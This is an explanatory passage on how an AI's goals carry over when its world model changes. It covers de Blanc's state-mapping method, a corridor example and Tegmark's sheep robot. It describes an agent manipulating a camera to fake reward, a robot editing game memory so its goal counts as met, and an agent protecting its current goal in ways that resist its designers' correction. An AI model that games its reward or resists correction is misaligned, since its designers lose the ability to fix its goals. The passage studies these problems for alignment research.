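5. Value each new state at the average value of the old states it maps to.

Let $T_0^x$ and $T_1^x$ contain the probabilities of moving between states after action $x$ in the old and new models, and let $A_0$ and $A_1$ contain the probabilities of each observation. The maps should then satisfy, as nearly as possible,

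$$\phi^{-1}T_0^x\,\phi\approx T_1^x,\quad \phi\,T_1^x\,\phi^{-1}\approx T_0^x,\quad A_0\,\phi\approx A_1,\quad A_1\,\phi^{-1}\approx A_0$$

A computer can search for maps that make the total mismatch small. De Blanc measures the mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another.

He tested this on an agent that can move left or right in a corridor and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. In its first model the corridor has four cells, but it then discovers that there are five. The table gives the best map the search found in ten runs. The last column adds a different goal, which gives one more point for each cell farther right in the old model.

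| Cell in the new model | Matching cell in the old model | Value for reaching the right end | Value for moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, at about even odds | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 3 |

For the original goal, the method implies that the agent should still go to the right end, as most people would expect. The result for the other goal is less clear. In the old model, every step to the right was worth one point, but now the two middle steps are worth half a point each. Making all four steps worth 0.75 would have been just as reasonable. The map was chosen to match the agent's predictions, and good predictions don't determine which of these values is correct.

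De Blanc also considers defining the goal by what the agent perceives. The agent's possible sequences of observations stay the same when its model changes, so such a goal never needs translating. AIXI works this way, since it maximizes the numbers it receives as reward. But de Blanc rejects this solution because designers care about the world outside the agent, and the agent might manipulate a signal that only represents that world. For example, a robot that values what the camera shows has a reason to hold up the card and no need to learn what a sheep is.

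### What counts as a saved sheep

The sheep robot might start with a model in which each of the 20 sheep is in the pasture, in the barn or eaten by the wolf. Its goal is to have as many sheep as possible in the barn. Many discoveries would leave this goal intact. If the robot learns that the barn has two rooms, it can count a sheep in either room as "in the barn", much as the agent in the corridor still knows which end is the right one.

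Suppose the robot then discovers that sheep can have lambs, and five are born in the pasture. Its old model had no state with more than 20 sheep. De Blanc's method values a new state at an average of old values, so a barn with 25 sheep is worth at most 20, the value of the best state in the old model. If the translation already assigns 20 once the adult sheep are inside, the robot has no reason to go back for the lambs.

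Tegmark's robot could make a more drastic discovery because it lives in a computer game. Suppose it learns that each sheep is an entry in the computer's memory, that one number in the entry records whether the sheep is in the barn, and that it can change this number directly. When it does, the sheep appears in the barn, the wolf can't reach it, and everything else happens as if the robot had led it there. De Blanc's method would translate this as a saved sheep, because the two states lead to the same predictions.

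The card in front of the camera changes only the robot's reward, but here the sheep really is in the barn, in the only sense the game provides. The robot has succeeded if the designers wanted safe sheep, but not if they wanted it to learn to herd. Both intentions fit the original instruction, and the robot can't learn which one they had by studying the game's memory.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and doesn't claim to have solved the general problem. The method takes too much computation for large models, and he leaves open what to do when an agent's sensors change or its model has no separate states to match. *What's a good ontology?* (2015) describes De Blanc's paper as a preliminary attempt whose main idea is that small changes to a model should produce only small changes in a goal. The essay adds that goals themselves depend on an ontology, so an agent has to choose each new ontology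 from the standpoint of its current one.

### Protecting the goal while learning

One reply to Tegmark is that an agent has a reason to protect its goal while it learns. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book describes a pill that would make you care about titanium cubes above everything else. After taking it, you would beg not to change back, but that is no reason to take it now, because you judge the pill by what you care about now. An agent that judges the pill by its present goal will refuse it too.

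A sheep robot could apply this to exploration. Suppose something along the fork has a probability *q* of permanently turning the robot into a flower picker before it saves any sheep. This is exactly as bad as the bomb by the robot's present goal, so with ten rounds left it should try the fork only if *q* is below about 12.1 percent. The planner can then treat Tegmark's tension as another trade-off to calculate. The robot might also look for a safer way to get the same knowledge, such as asking a shepherd to describe the fork without mentioning flowers.

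This works only for changes the agent can foresee and control. The AI that wanted to save souls couldn't have known that studying human beings would remove the basis of its goal. When a system learns through training, the updates that improve its predictions may also change what it pursues, without the system getting a choice.

Even an agent with full control over its own design needs to know what keeping its goal would mean. A titanium-cube AI can reject happiness as a goal because it can compare the number of cubes each option would produce. The sheep robot can't make that kind of comparison when it considers whether lambs count. One version of its goal includes lambs and another doesn't, but the two agree about every situation in the robot's old model. Its old goal can't settle which version is better because it doesn't specify a value for lambs.

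If the robot settles on the wrong version, its reason to protect that version would also be a reason to resist correction by its designers. Tegmark discusses one possible answer, *corrigibility*, which means designing an AI that doesn't mind if people occasionally switch it off and change its goals. The designers could then tell the robot that lambs count, but they would first have to notice the problem and understand the robot's new model well enough to fix it. De Blanc points out that people can assign values to states by hand only if they understand the ontology, and they may not understand one that an agent has learned for itself.
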